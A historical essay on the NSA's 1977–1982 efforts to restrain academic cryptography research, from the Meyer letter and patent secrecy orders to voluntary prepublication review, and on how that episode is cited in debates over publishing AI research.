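# NSA pressure on academic cryptography (1977–1982) as a precedent for AI publication restrictions

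## The 1977 letter, the secrecy orders and the research grants

Between 1977 and 1982, the US National Security Agency (NSA) and a small community of university researchers argued over who should decide what was published about cryptography, the design of codes. The NSA intercepts and deciphers foreign communications and protects the US government's own. Until the mid-1970s, few people outside the agency and its foreign counterparts worked on the subject. In July 1977, an NSA employee warned an engineering society that publishing cryptography papers could violate arms export law. Over the next three years, the agency also obtained secrecy orders against two groups of inventors and objected to two federal research grants. The dispute led to an arrangement under which researchers could voluntarily send papers to the NSA before publication. That arrangement is now cited in arguments about publishing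 AI research. The question arose again in 2026, when, according to The New York Times, the NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their work on cryptography.

### What changed in 1976, and why the NSA minded

In a traditional code the sender and receiver use the same secret key, so they need a safe way to share it beforehand. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published "New Directions in Cryptography", which described a way to avoid this. In public-key cryptography each user has two related keys, one for locking messages and one for unlocking them, and can publish the first without giving away the second. The House Committee on Government Operations, in *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980), compared the system to a mailbox with two combinations. Anyone may have the combination for putting letters in, but only the owner has the one for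 taking them out. Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) soon devised a working scheme, known as RSA. Scientific American described it in August 1977, and 7,000 people wrote to MIT for the technical report.

None of this drew on government secrets, and the NSA acknowledged this. But Corrigan-Gibbs (2014), in Stanford's alumni magazine, quotes an internal NSA history ("Now it was out in the open") according to which the agency regarded the Diffie-Hellman technique as classified anyway.

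The NSA feared that a foreign government following the open literature might learn that its own codes were weak and replace them, or might adopt new ones that the agency could not break. It also feared that academics might rediscover and publish principles that American code machines relied on, which would help foreign codebreakers. This second fear was greater because codes stay in service for a long time. *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982), a study for a National Academies panel, reported that the NSA was then designing equipment to last through 2030, while some machines still in use dated from soon after the Second World War. A published advance could shorten the useful life of the older machines by years.

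Outsiders could not judge how serious the danger was. Vice Admiral Bobby Ray Inman, who became the NSA's director in July 1977, told a House subcommittee in 1980 that there were documented cases in which American publications had caused the country to lose vital information, but that he could not describe them in an open hearing. He also said that academics had so far found nothing the government had not examined years before, and that his staff worried mostly about what those academics might achieve in ten years.

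Hellman replied that the agency had overlooked the threat that weak commercial codes themselves posed to national security, now that companies were starting to keep and send their records by computer. Wallerstein similarly argued that too much secrecy in research could damage the security it was meant to protect, because foreign agents might wreck the economy by tampering with financial data and strong encryption in business was one defence. Inman later moved partway towards this view. He told Corrigan-Gibbs that the new codes had spread more slowly than he expected and had done less harm to interception than he feared, and that today he would be asking how soon they could protect private as well as government information.

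### The Meyer letter

The warning came from Joseph A. Meyer of Bethesda, Maryland, a member of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE). His letter dates from July 7, 1977, according to the file name of the copy listed in *Cryptome published the Joseph Meyer 1977 letter to IEEE and responses* (Young, 2021). Meyer gave only his home address and wrote to E. K. Gannett, the IEEE's staff director of publishing services according to *Privacy, cryptography and free research* (Unger, 1977).

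He wrote that he had noticed IEEE groups "publishing and exporting technical articles on encryption and cryptology", a field covered by the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). Those regulations require a licence to export weapons or technical data about them. He named no authors, but he listed the issues of two IEEE periodicals in which Hellman's articles had appeared. He also cited the laws on atomic secrets and on classified information. He concluded that "these modern weapons technologies, uncontrollably disseminated, could have more than academic effect."

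The IEEE was due to hold a symposium on information theory at Cornell University that October, with several cryptography papers on the programme. On Meyer's reading, the speakers and the IEEE risked prosecution unless they first obtained State Department licences. In a talk reported in SciLogs' *The Professor vs. the NSA*, Hellman remembered the penalty as "something like five years in jail", though he was not certain of the figure.

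Gannett circulated the letter to the IEEE's Information Theory Group without comment. Copies reached the press, and two reporters at the journal Science, Deborah Shapley and Gina Kolata, found out that Meyer worked for the NSA. The IEEE deliberated and went ahead with the symposium.

Hellman asked Stanford's lawyer, John Schwartz, whether he could still publish. Hellman explained that he had earlier tried to avoid the NSA's areas of work, but its staff would not tell him which topics those were. Schwartz found that neither the executive order on classified information nor the Atomic Energy Act seemed to prevent publication of unclassified work on codes. Read broadly, the Arms Export Control Act of 1976, the statute behind ITAR, might treat a talk as an export, but a prosecution might well fail on First Amendment grounds. He concluded that publication was lawful, while noting that "at least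 one contrary view" existed, namely Meyer's. He also told Hellman that if a court convicted him, "we can't pay your fine and we can't go to jail for you."

This opinion arrived three days before the symposium. Two of the papers were by Hellman's students Ralph Merkle and Steve Pohlig, who would normally have presented them, but Schwartz advised against it. The students were not Stanford employees, so the university would have found it harder to justify paying their legal bills, and a long court case would harm a new PhD more than a tenured professor. Merkle and Pohlig at first wanted to speak anyway, but after talking to their families they agreed to let Hellman do it. On October 10, 1977, they stood beside him on the stage while he gave their papers, and the government took no action.

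The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, in *Involvement of NSA in the Development of the Data Encryption Standard* (1978), found that Meyer wrote the letter on his own initiative, as an IEEE member, and that no NSA official prompted him. The committee's staff had interviewed people at the NSA and the IEEE, among others, but the public version of their study is a four-page summary that covers this point in one sentence and gives no reasons.

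The committee's finding is probably right. Meyer wrote from home, and according to Corrigan-Gibbs he did so on Inman's first day as director, which makes an order from Inman unlikely, though a lower-ranking superior could have given one. Others at the agency shared Meyer's opinion, but that doesn't show that any of them told him to write. In April 1977, eleven weeks before the letter, two NSA officials had told the National Science Foundation (NSF), which pays for much American university research, that a presidential directive gave the NSA "control" over cryptographic work. When the NSF's staff said they knew of no such directive for research, the officials remarked that they would have to get a law passed.

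The people who had to decide whether to speak at Cornell knew only that the letter's writer worked for the NSA. Inman still declined to discuss the letter in October 1978, in the first press interview that any director of the agency had given. In a speech the following January, he called it a personal initiative, citing the Senate committee.

### Whether export law reached an academic paper

Meyer's reading of the rules had some basis in their text. The US Munitions List, which sets out what ITAR covers, included cryptographic devices and technical data about them. The version of the rules that the House Committee on Government Operations reproduced in 1980 defined technical data as any unclassified information that someone could use to design or make a listed item, and any technology that advanced the state of the art in a field of significant military use. Disclosing such data to a foreigner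 inside the United States counted as exporting them, and the rules expressly mentioned disclosure at symposia. A mathematician who explained a new cipher at Cornell with a foreign visitor in the room was therefore arguably exporting technical data covered by ITAR.

Material already on sale or in public libraries was exempt from the rules, but a footnote made the author or publisher responsible for obtaining government approval to publish technical data. Publishing a paper without that approval could therefore be a violation, even though the paper would be exempt once it was publicly available.

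If ITAR did require approval first, it was a prior restraint, a government bar on speech before it is published, which is highly suspect under US constitutional law. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, examined the question for President Carter's science adviser, Frank Press. Its memorandum of May 11, 1978, *Constitutionality Under the First Amendment of ITAR Restrictions on Public Cryptography*, concluded that the licensing scheme was unconstitutional as applied to ideas that private scientists had developed themselves, because it restrained publication without meaningful safeguards. The office thought prepublication review might be constitutional if it had proper procedures and precisely drawn guidelines.

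The department did not release the memorandum. A House subcommittee put it on the public record in February 1980. As late as that September, nobody had given copies to the public members of the Public Cryptography Study Group, which was working on a scheme for reviewing papers.

Inman had seen it and disagreed. He relied on *United States v. Edler Industries*, a 1978 case about a company convicted of exporting missile data without a licence. The appeals court rejected the company's free-speech defence, but did so by reading the export statute narrowly, as covering only data significantly related to specific items on the Munitions List. The Office of Legal Counsel answered that August that the ruling was useful for blueprints of military equipment but settled nothing about cryptographic ideas.

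In his January 1979 speech, NSA director Inman said that, to his knowledge, the law placed "no limitations whatsoever" on publishing privately developed cryptography within the United States, or on sending the publications abroad. This contradicted the central claim of Meyer's letter, at least for journals. The State Department clarified in February 1980 that domestic publication needed no approval and that the rules did not cover basic theoretical research. But academic presentations that disclosed technical data to foreigners still needed permission, and the department counted any algorithm "purporting to have advanced cryptologic application" as technical data. Hellman's session at Cornell could have needed permission even under the clarified rules.

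Later lawyers mostly agreed with the 1978 memorandum. In 1981 the Office of Legal Counsel reviewed a new draft of ITAR and advised the State Department to narrow it rather than leave that to the courts. Pierce (1984), in *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment*, noted that the memorandum was not binding but reached the same conclusion with a fuller argument, reasoning that a valid prior restraint requires mandatory court review, which ITAR lacked, and that it was doubtful Congress had authorised restraints on publication at all. Pierce wanted a statute providing for limited review instead. The government prosecuted nobody over the Cornell papers, so no judge ruled on Meyer's theory as applied to them.

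The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence found no harassment of researchers but concluded that the unclear rules created an uncertainty that was bad for scholarly work. The NSA also sometimes got its way by asking. Cipher Deavours, an editor of the journal Cryptologia, told the House subcommittee about three articles that did not appear in the journal after NSA officials intervened. One was by a Bell Labs researcher on how to break an obsolete cipher machine, and another was from Sandia Laboratories on prime numbers connected with RSA. The third was Deavours's own, on how Polish codebreakers had attacked the German Enigma machine before the war. He had sent it to the agency voluntarily and asked for an answer in two weeks. About three months later, an official telephoned and asked him not to publish it because "it would hurt us". Deavours was willing to hold the paper back but said he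 had wanted a decent reason. This is one editor's account, and in it the NSA did not rely on ITAR or any other legal power.

### Secrecy orders on two inventions

The NSA did have extensive legal power over patents. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the Patent Office must order an applicant to keep an invention secret if the head of a defence agency is of the opinion that disclosing it would harm national security. Anyone who wilfully breaks the order faces up to two years in prison and a $10,000 fine. A Patent Office official told Congress that the office might query an NSA request but would carry it out. Inventors could appeal to the Secretary of Commerce, but the Secretary had never decided such an appeal, and no court had reviewed whether an order was appropriate.

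George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee, invented a cipher device with help from an NSF grant. A foundation linked to the university applied for a patent on it in October 1977. An order obtained by the NSA arrived on April 21, 1978. It forbade Davida, a graduate student and the foundation to discuss the principles of the device with anyone except federal agents, and gave no reason or end date.

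The order was difficult for Davida because his work was already in circulation. The department's secretary might have sent the technical report to anyone who asked, and he had put some of the material in a grant proposal. He had to supply the names of everyone he had sent the report to, which meant drawing colleagues into the order, and he worried that he might have to prove he was not the source of a leak. The university's chancellor wrote to the NSF for help. The Milwaukee Sentinel broke the story, The New York Times took it up, and on June 15 Davida received a one-paragraph notice that the order was over, eight weeks after it began.

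Around the time of Davida's order, the NSA also obtained a secrecy order against Carl Nicolai, William Raike and David Miller, who had applied from Seattle for a patent on a cheap voice scrambler for telephones and radios. Nicolai publicly accused the agency of planning to limit Americans' privacy. The Patent Office lifted the order on October 11, 1978, and the inventors had their patent by February 1980.

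Inman said Davida's order was a bureaucratic error, made by middle management over material already in the open literature. The scrambler, he said, had divided his senior staff, and he had personally chosen to "err on the side of national security". He told Science that this decision had gone through a new review procedure, which he had set up because of the Davida affair. The dates do not fit this account well, since the two orders came within days of each other. Perhaps he was describing a decision to keep the scrambler order in force.

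He also maintained that academic freedom had never been at stake, because a professor who published in a journal instead of seeking a patent could not have received an order. He was roughly correct about the law, since the Act applied only to people who applied for patents and was of no use once an invention was public. But the argument was weaker as an answer to Davida, because most of the profit from a patent would have gone to his university, which could spend it on research.

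The orders kept one invention officially secret for eight weeks and the other for about six months, but they also made both famous. Inman complained that the scrambler's promoters were using the agency's interest to advertise it. From then on, a board of senior NSA employees had to agree before the agency asked for an order, and by 1980 it had only seven in force, six of them on inventions from the 1930s. The House Committee on Government Operations welcomed the change but said that an unjustified order could not be excused as a "well-meaning mid-level blunder", because the Act gives the decision to the head of an agency.

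### The Adleman and Rivest grants

The NSA could also put pressure on researchers through their grants, though it had far less legal authority to do so. In June 1975 an NSF grantee who also worked with the NSA told Fred Weingarten, an NSF official, that only the NSA could legally fund research in cryptography. Weingarten held up new grants in the field while he checked. Within a week the NSF's lawyers reported that they could find no such statute, and that the NSA's own legal office knew of none. Pierce describes this as an attempt by the NSA to stop all NSF grants for cryptology, but the surviving memoranda show only a claim by one grantee.

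The NSA's visit to the NSF in April 1977 was official. Afterwards, the NSF agreed to send cryptography proposals to the NSA for technical comment, on condition that it would accept no secret reviews, in which the NSA advised against a grant without giving its reasons. Three weeks later one of the visitors, Cecil Corry, wrote to thank the NSF for agreeing to consider "the security implications" of applications. John Pasta, who ran the NSF division concerned, told his superiors that he had not agreed to this.

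Seeing proposals in advance did not help the agency much. It had reviewed and approved an earlier application from Rivest, who later used the money in developing RSA. According to the internal history quoted by Corrigan-Gibbs, Rivest had worded the proposal so generally that the NSA "did not spot the threat".

In July and August 1980, Inman wrote to the NSF about new proposals from Adleman and Rivest. According to Wallerstein, the NSA had concluded that publishing the probable results openly would seriously harm national security, and it wanted both men to seek its funding instead. On August 14 an NSF official called Adleman and told him the foundation would not fund parts of his project. When Adleman pressed him, the official called it an "interagency matter". Inman called Adleman the next day and offered him NSA funding. In public, Inman said the agency simply wanted to begin funding such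 research and had found two good proposals to start with, an explanation that omits the warning in his letters.

Adleman turned the offer down. He wondered whether the NSA would cut off his funds if it later decided to classify his results and he refused, and whether he would have any right to a hearing. Rivest said he was shocked, because Adleman was studying the basic question of what makes a computation hard or easy.

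After the story appeared in Science and on the front page of The New York Times, the NSF announced that it would continue to support cryptography. It approved Adleman's grant on December 9, 1980, with a new condition in the award letter. Adleman had to tell the foundation immediately of any results that might require classification and hold back publication while it reviewed them, provided that the review took no more than sixty days. If the government did classify the results, he had to help secure all his notes and papers.

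The clause restrained publication, but only within limits. It relied on researchers to recognise what might be sensitive, and they could publish if the reviewers missed the deadline. It was binding only as a term of a grant, so it did not apply to researchers who took no federal money. The NSF had no authority to classify anything itself, and the House Committee on Government Operations found "no law, policy or regulation" to support the NSA's claims over public cryptography research.

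MIT, where Rivest worked, still objected. The clause conflicted with the institute's policy on cryptographic research, and MIT considered it unnecessary because it already sent its cryptography results to the NSA when it sent them to other specialists for comment. The two sides negotiated different wording, and Rivest received his grant on September 25, 1981, more than a year after Inman's letters.

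Both men ended up with NSF money for work that the NSA had wanted to take over, which counts against Pierce's conclusion that the NSA had acquired control of the NSF's funding in this field. The NSA got delay, a review clause in one award and a negotiated version of that clause in the other. It also started its own unclassified grants programme, which made its first award in the 1982 fiscal year. In April 1982 President Reagan signed a new executive order on classified information, which required grantees to protect any results they believed needed classification. As Wallerstein noted, this left researchers to make the first judgment about what was too sensitive to publish.

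## Voluntary review by the NSA and what came of it

### From a draft law to a committee

After the Meyer letter, NSA director Bobby Inman asked a panel of his senior staff what to do about academic cryptography. According to Corrigan-Gibbs, the panel gave him three options: do nothing, seek a law that gave the government more control, or persuade companies and universities to cooperate without one. The panel thought the damage was already too serious for the NSA to do nothing.

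Inman sought a law. Corrigan-Gibbs, relying on NSA documents and Hellman's memory, likens the proposal to the Atomic Energy Act, which treats information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone produces it, even a private citizen with no access to government files. The NSA's lawyers drafted a milder bill that also covered private research but limited how long it could be kept secret. It would have created a board with power to restrict sensitive cryptographic material for up to five years, and offenders would have faced up to five years in prison. The bill failed because Congress wanted to free American business from Pentagon restrictions on trade and President Carter's staff wanted less Pentagon control over academic work. Inman still wanted a law. Technology Stories' *Regulating Contested Reality* quotes his public speech of January 1979, in which he answered those who thought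 the government had too much power over private cryptography: "in candor, my concern is that the government has too little."

By then Inman was also talking to academics. At the University of California, Berkeley, he met with a hostile group of faculty and made no progress for an hour. Then the vice chancellor, Michael Heyman, asked his colleagues to suppose that Inman was telling the truth about the danger and to say how they would deal with it. The group began discussing possible compromises, and the faculty asked for a go-between whom both sides could trust.

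The American Council on Education, an association of colleges and universities, took on that role. At Inman's request, it convened the Public Cryptography Study Group in 1980 with money from the NSF. The nine members were university administrators, NSA general counsel Daniel Schwartz, and mathematicians and computer scientists nominated by their professional societies.

Wallerstein reports that the Study Group at first did not want national security to limit its options, but eventually accepted the need for some restraint as a working hypothesis. It could not test the hypothesis because its members neither sought nor obtained security clearances. The group rejected a mandatory system, which would have required authors to send the NSA every paper on cryptography, as the NSA defined the subject. One reason was that, without clearances, the members did not think they could judge how much secrecy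 was necessary. They also expected researchers to cooperate more readily with a voluntary system.

Accounts differ on how much the NSA wanted compulsion. Susan Landau wrote in *Primes, Codes and the National Security Agency* (1983) that the agency preferred a voluntary agreement but made clear that it might seek a law. Diffie and Landau wrote in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (2005) that it had hoped the Study Group would recommend legal restraints. The agency's proposals to the group support the later account. According to Pierce, the NSA suggested either compulsory review before publication or criminal penalties afterwards for anything "likely to have a discernible adverse impact on the national security". Under both accounts, the group's members knew that the agency might go to Congress if they offered it nothing.

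### How the review worked

On January 5, 1981, the Study Group approved a two-year experiment with these steps:

1. The NSA consulted the technical societies, decided which areas of research it wanted to see, and invited authors to send in their manuscripts.
2. An author who was willing sent the manuscript to the NSA and to a journal at the same time.
3. The NSA returned it promptly. If it wanted changes, cuts or a delay, it gave its reasons "to the extent feasible".
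4. An author who disagreed could appeal to five reviewers, two appointed by the NSA's director and three by the President's science adviser. Landau adds that they would hold high security clearances, and that their opinion would not bind the NSA.
5. The author and the journal then decided for themselves. Neither had to take part in the first place or comply with any request.

An author could therefore publish even if everyone involved advised against it. The third step was less favorable to authors, since the NSA could still ask an author to cut material without explaining why, as it had when it phoned Cipher Deavours about his Enigma article.

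The American Mathematical Society publicised the NSA's requests without endorsing them. The Association for Computing Machinery encouraged its authors to submit papers to the NSA for review but did not ask whether they had.

One paper's history shows how far practice could depart from this plan. Its author, Ralph Merkle, was one of the two students who had stood beside Hellman at Cornell in 1977, and by 1989 he worked for Xerox in California. The US government's standard cipher at the time, the Data Encryption Standard (DES), suited special-purpose chips but ran slowly as software. Merkle designed two ciphers for software, which would give people strong encryption without extra equipment.

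Xerox gave copies of the paper to outside colleagues. *Paper on Codes Is Sent Despite U.S. Objections* (Markoff, 1989) reports that the company also showed it to government officials while seeking an export licence for a program. Company executives said the NSA reviewed the paper and told them it preferred that the paper not be published. The NSA's spokeswoman said the agency had no record of any review. In July, Xerox told Merkle that he could not submit the paper to a journal.

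John Gilmore, a computer consultant who had obtained a copy from one of the reviewers, then posted the text on a network that reached more than 8,000 sites. His announcement, *Merkle's "A Software Encryption Function" now published and available* (Gilmore, 1989), relied on the exemption in export law for published material. He had already distributed printed copies and was offering more for $10 each, so he argued that the text was public and anyone could send it abroad. He also alleged that the NSA had threatened to stop buying from Xerox. The company's vice president for research denied it and called the matter a business decision. Merkle told the sites that he disagreed with what Gilmore had done.

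Neither Markoff nor Gilmore mentions an appeal to the five reviewers. The author's right to ignore the NSA was of little use to Merkle, because Xerox made the decision. If Xerox's version is correct, the NSA also made a request that is missing from its own records.

### Davida's dissent

George Davida, whose invention had been under a secrecy order in 1978, was the only member of the Study Group to reject the plan. He wrote a minority report opposing any restraint. The majority answered him mostly through the way it designed the system.

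He argued that nobody could reliably separate basic research from knowledge that applied directly to working code systems. For example, the RSA cipher is secure only if it is very hard to factor the product of two large primes, so an advance in pure number theory could break it. Landau asked whether the NSA meant to suppress work on factoring. The majority's solution was to have the NSA choose the research areas after consulting the societies, but this made it no easier to separate basic research from applied knowledge.

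Davida also doubted that the NSA's attempt to control publication was legal, and cited the Justice Department's 1978 memorandum against the export rules. The majority had a good answer to this objection, since the law treats a request that an author may refuse very differently from a licence that an author must obtain.

Davida feared that voluntary review would be a first step towards compulsory review, although the majority had rejected a compulsory system and recommended only a trial. His fear had some basis, since according to Pierce the NSA threatened to turn to restrictive laws when researchers were slow to cooperate, but no compulsory system followed. He also worried that the NSA would use the Study Group's report as evidence that controls were necessary. The majority had accepted that necessity only as a hypothesis, but the NSA could easily have left this out when citing the report.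 Diffie and Landau nevertheless call the agency's attempt to gain legal control over research a dramatic failure, which suggests that the report did little to help the NSA.

Davida's broadest argument was that the public would gain far more from open research than the NSA stood to lose, and that withholding results would harm the quality of the research. He wrote that the agency should "perform its mission in the old-fashioned way: stay ahead of others." The majority did not claim to know how large the NSA's losses might be and provisionally took the agency's word that they mattered. Davida had good reasons for thinking the benefits large, but he had seen no classified evidence either, so he was guessing about the NSA's losses.

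Advisers to the NSF sided with him. The Christian Science Monitor's *A 'threat' to free research* reported in June 1981 that an NSF advisory committee wanted researchers only to inform the NSA of their papers. The agency would then have to take legal action to stop publication. A subcommittee's report that July called the Study Group's system "unnecessary, unprecedented" and likely to damage American research.

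### What the numbers show

Wallerstein wrote in 1982 that about 46 papers had gone through the procedure. The NSA thought that two of them had implications for national security, and the parties settled both cases to everyone's satisfaction. Landau gives a lower count of 35 papers, with "minor changes" suggested in two. Her later article, *Zero Knowledge and the Department of Defense* (1988), puts the total by then at more than 500. The NSA would no longer give her exact figures and said only that it had asked for changes in "a small number". In 1989 its spokeswoman told Markoff that it approved about 93 percent of submissions. At that rate, the agency would have withheld approval from about 35 of the first 500 papers.

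These figures are good evidence that the NSA did not object to most of what it reviewed, but much weaker evidence about cryptography as a whole. Submission was voluntary, and authors who expected trouble had the most reason not to submit. Others, such as those at MIT, submitted routinely. The share of papers that drew an objection might have been higher or lower if everyone had taken part. The figures also omit research that people abandoned or never started because of the reviews, and they cannot show whether the two flagged papers would have done any harm.

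In a 1988 article, Landau also reported that at least one researcher withheld a piece of work at the NSA's request. Some computer scientists told her that even voluntary review discouraged research. She concluded, however, that the field's early fears of suppression had not come true and that relations with the agency had become fairly comfortable. The NSA had reason to keep them that way, because authors were sending it early news of their discoveries.

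Pierce concluded in 1984 that the system "has failed". His first reason was that researchers had "all but officially ignored" it, a phrase he took from the journalist James Bamford's 1982 book on the NSA. That claim was doubtful even then. Wallerstein estimated that the field published fewer than 100 papers a year, so 46 submissions in less than two years would be more than a fifth of its output. By 1988 the claim was plainly out of date. Pierce's second reason was that a voluntary system could not guarantee the uniform review that the NSA wanted, and this remained true however many papers researchers submitted.

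The NSA was dissatisfied for the same reason. Wallerstein reports that it worried most that a "blockbuster" paper, one describing a radical breakthrough, would slip through and do serious damage. It expected the chance of this to grow as business interest drew more people into the field. It also disliked reviewing a paper while a journal was doing the same, since outside referees would already have the text. A low rate of objections did not ease the main worry, because if most of the danger came from one paper in several hundred, the system could handle all the others smoothly and still fail. Hellman told Corrigan-Gibbs that the problem would have been hard to solve even with a law, because researchers would "give 100 talks before they submit it for publication."

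### Why cryptography was unusual

Wallerstein, writing for a National Academies panel on research secrecy in general, listed three features of cryptography that anyone copying the arrangement in another field would have to take into account. First, cryptography had few papers and only a few dozen researchers, most of whom worked with one another. Second, the agency with the main interest in it, the NSA, was technically competent and used cryptography itself. Third, papers that would interfere with the NSA's work were rare. He thought the government would find it much harder in other fields to judge how a single paper might affect national security.

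The first of these was already changing, as the 500 submissions by 1988 show. The third is weaker than it looks, because the low number of problem papers came at least partly from a review that authors could avoid. The NSF's subcommittee also doubted that cryptography was especially dangerous. It thought that many areas of basic research posed as great a threat, and that cryptography stood out because one government agency had controlled it for nearly thirty years.

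A 1987 case supports the second feature, the NSA's competence. Adi Shamir, one of the inventors of RSA, and Uriel Feige and Amos Fiat, all at Israel's Weizmann Institute, had found a way for people to prove their identity without revealing the secret that proves it. A smart card holds secret numbers, and a terminal sends it random challenges. Only a card that holds these numbers can keep answering correctly, and an eavesdropper who records every answer learns nothing that would help to imitate the card.

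The three applied for an American patent in July 1986. The application mentioned possible military uses, so the Patent Office had to show it to the defence agencies. On January 6, 1987, three days before its deadline, the office imposed a secrecy order at the Army's request. The order required the inventors to warn every American who knew of the work not to disclose it, and to report every foreigner who knew of it. They had spent the previous summer lecturing on it in Israel, Europe and the United States.

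Colleagues and a New York Times reporter called the NSA, whose cryptologists knew that the work was foreign and already public. The government withdrew the order within two days. The NSA would not comment, but Shamir publicly thanked "the NSA guys" for their help behind the scenes. Defence officials told Landau that the Army's evaluators would not have asked for the order if they had known these facts. Landau did not conclude from this that the NSA should do all such reviews, since the NSA itself might ask for secrecy in another case.

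### From papers to products

Arms export law could still stop papers in other fields. According to Pierce, three government departments threatened to use it in August 1982 and forced more than a hundred unclassified papers out of an international symposium on optical engineering in San Diego. In cryptography, the voluntary reviews continued for about a decade, which would put their end around the start of the 1990s. Inman told Corrigan-Gibbs that they eventually "fell apart" because uses for cryptography had multiplied.

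By then the government had found a more effective method. Diffie and Landau argue that officials soon realised they could control which products reached the market, even though they could not control research. Encryption products still counted as munitions, so a company needed a separate licence for each foreign customer. Getting one could take months, and companies that sold through dealers often did not know who the final customer was.

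The rules weakened encryption inside the United States as well. A typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad and did not want the expense of two versions of a product, particularly when the two had to work together. Foreign customers would also know they were getting second best if a company sold a stronger version at home. Many companies therefore sold the exportable version to everyone.

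In 1992 the NSA agreed to speed up approval of some products with keys of up to 40 bits. Each extra bit doubles the work of trying every key, so the 56-bit keys of DES were about 65,000 times harder to search. A personal computer of the time could break a 40-bit message in about a month. But an agency that intercepts huge numbers of messages has only a fraction of a second to decide whether each is worth keeping, so even weak encryption would have been a serious obstacle if enough people had used it.

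Publication remained much harder to restrict. Philip Zimmermann's email program, Pretty Good Privacy, used keys far longer than the export rules allowed. A federal grand jury investigated him for over a year and then dropped the case. MIT Press published the program's source code as a book, in a typeface that computers could easily scan, and the government did not challenge it. In 1996 the Commerce Department took over regulation of most cryptographic exports, and in January 2000 it relaxed the rules enough that the industry considered the change a victory.

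### Hellman and Inman in hindsight

Inman later came to think that the new codes had done less harm than he had feared because, as he told Corrigan-Gibbs, few people outside governments wanted the strong systems that became available. He had also come to worry about the opposite danger, that poor security in private companies could badly damage national security, much as Hellman had argued in 1977. He cited the theft of parts of the designs for the F-35 fighter jet as evidence.

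The two men became friends. Hellman did not regard the outcome as a vindication, because he was unhappy with how he had made his decisions. He recalled thinking at the height of the dispute, "Forget about what's right. Go with this, you've got a tiger by the tail." Years later he recognised the same attitude in a documentary in which the makers of the atomic bomb explained why they had carried on after Germany's defeat. It seemed to him that they had decided what they wanted to do and then found reasons for it. Hellman told Corrigan-Gibbs that he would still have done most of what he did, but that it "could have been something as bad as inventing nuclear weapons".

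## How the precedent is used in debates about publishing AI research

### GPT-2 and the arguments it set off

In February 2019 the AI company OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write plausible English prose, but withheld the larger versions because it feared people would use them to mass-produce fake product reviews, comments and news stories. Over the next nine months it released larger and larger versions, each time looking at what people had done with the smaller ones. OpenAI called this staged release "an experiment in responsible disclosure". "Responsible disclosure" is a term from computer security, where a person who finds a flaw in a program often tells its maker before telling the public.

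AI researchers were used to publishing their papers, code and models freely. In 2018, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* asked what they could learn from how other sciences assess risks before publication. It also described possible institutions that would hold back a result until safeguards were ready while still crediting its authors as first. A year later, researchers had an actual case to argue about, GPT-2.

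*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) describes the reaction to OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-2. Richard Socher, chief scientist at Salesforce, first objected that such models were not dangerous. When his own team published one in full, he said that the models did carry dangers, but that this was a reason to publish them, because defenders needed to study them. Two master's students at Brown University built and published their own version of GPT-2 to show that withholding it was futile. A University of Washington team designed a model called Grover to write fake news, and published the code so that others could work on defences. OpenAI and its critics both borrowed ideas from computer security, but Shevlane and Dafoe doubted that the lessons of that field carried over to AI.

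### Who cites the NSA episode

Several works that compare AI with other fields do not discuss the 1981 arrangement for cryptography, which seems an obvious comparison because it was a working system for reviewing research before publication. Shevlane and Dafoe mention cryptography once, in a list of relatively secretive fields that also includes biosecurity and nuclear security. *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions* (Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues, 2023) reviews how biology, cybersecurity and nuclear technology handle dangerous information, but does not cover cryptography.

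Others cite cryptography as a model of openness. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) starts from Auguste Kerckhoffs's 1883 principle that a cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows how it works. Designers can therefore publish their ciphers and invite everyone to look for weaknesses, as the US standards agency now requires of candidates for its official ciphers. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Publication Norms for Responsible AI* (2020) describes cryptographers similarly. Cryptography was in fact both secretive and open, because the NSA's cryptographers worked in secret while the academics published. But readers learn little from a general appeal to "cryptography" about what happened when the NSA tried to restrain the academics.

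In the Oxford thesis *Who will govern artificial intelligence?* (2019), Jade Leung uses three historical cases, cryptography, aerospace and biotechnology, to predict how governments, companies and researchers will behave over AI. Leung covers the Meyer letter, the secrecy orders, Adleman's grant and the Study Group, and concludes that during the 1980s the NSA showed signs of accepting that restricting research was "an increasingly futile effort".

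Leung presents Meyer's letter as part of an NSA campaign, although the Senate committee found that he had acted on his own. She also reports that the NSA suggested changes to under 10 percent of the papers it reviewed, but she cites the Study Group's 1981 report, which came out before the reviews began. The figure is still plausible, since the NSA said in 1989 that it approved about 93 percent.

Recent proposals to restrict AI research draw instead on the government's compulsory powers. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty that would ban some AI research, notes that the government has placed hundreds of secrecy orders on patents related to cryptography. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) proposes that high-risk organisations and researchers submit their results to an official body before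 publication, and cites the Invention Secrecy Act and the Atomic Energy Act. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) calls the Atomic Energy Act "a ready precedent" for classifying AI research, but accepts that any such scheme must conform to the law.

The events of 1977–81 make these precedents look weaker. The Invention Secrecy Act binds only people who apply for patents, so it would not stop an AI researcher who posts a result online. The NSA's two disputed orders of 1978 ended that same year. Inman wanted powers over cryptography comparable to those in the Atomic Energy Act, but could not get even a milder bill passed. A law to classify private AI research would also face the constitutional objection the Justice Department raised in 1978 to licensing private scientists' ideas.

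### Whether publication helps attackers or defenders

Shevlane and Dafoe suggest comparing fields without relying on analogies, by asking whether a publication would do more to help people misuse the research or to help people prevent misuse.

How much publication helps attackers depends on whether they would have obtained the knowledge anyway and whether they could apply it. It makes the most difference to people who are skilled enough to use a result but could not have discovered it. How much it helps defenders depends on whether an effective defence exists, how many more people would look for one after publication, and how hard it would be to put in place everywhere. Shevlane and Dafoe reject the argument, common among researchers, that someone else will soon publish the same thing. They suggest that researchers ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. The test covers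 only security, so a paper could fail it and still be worth publishing for its other benefits.

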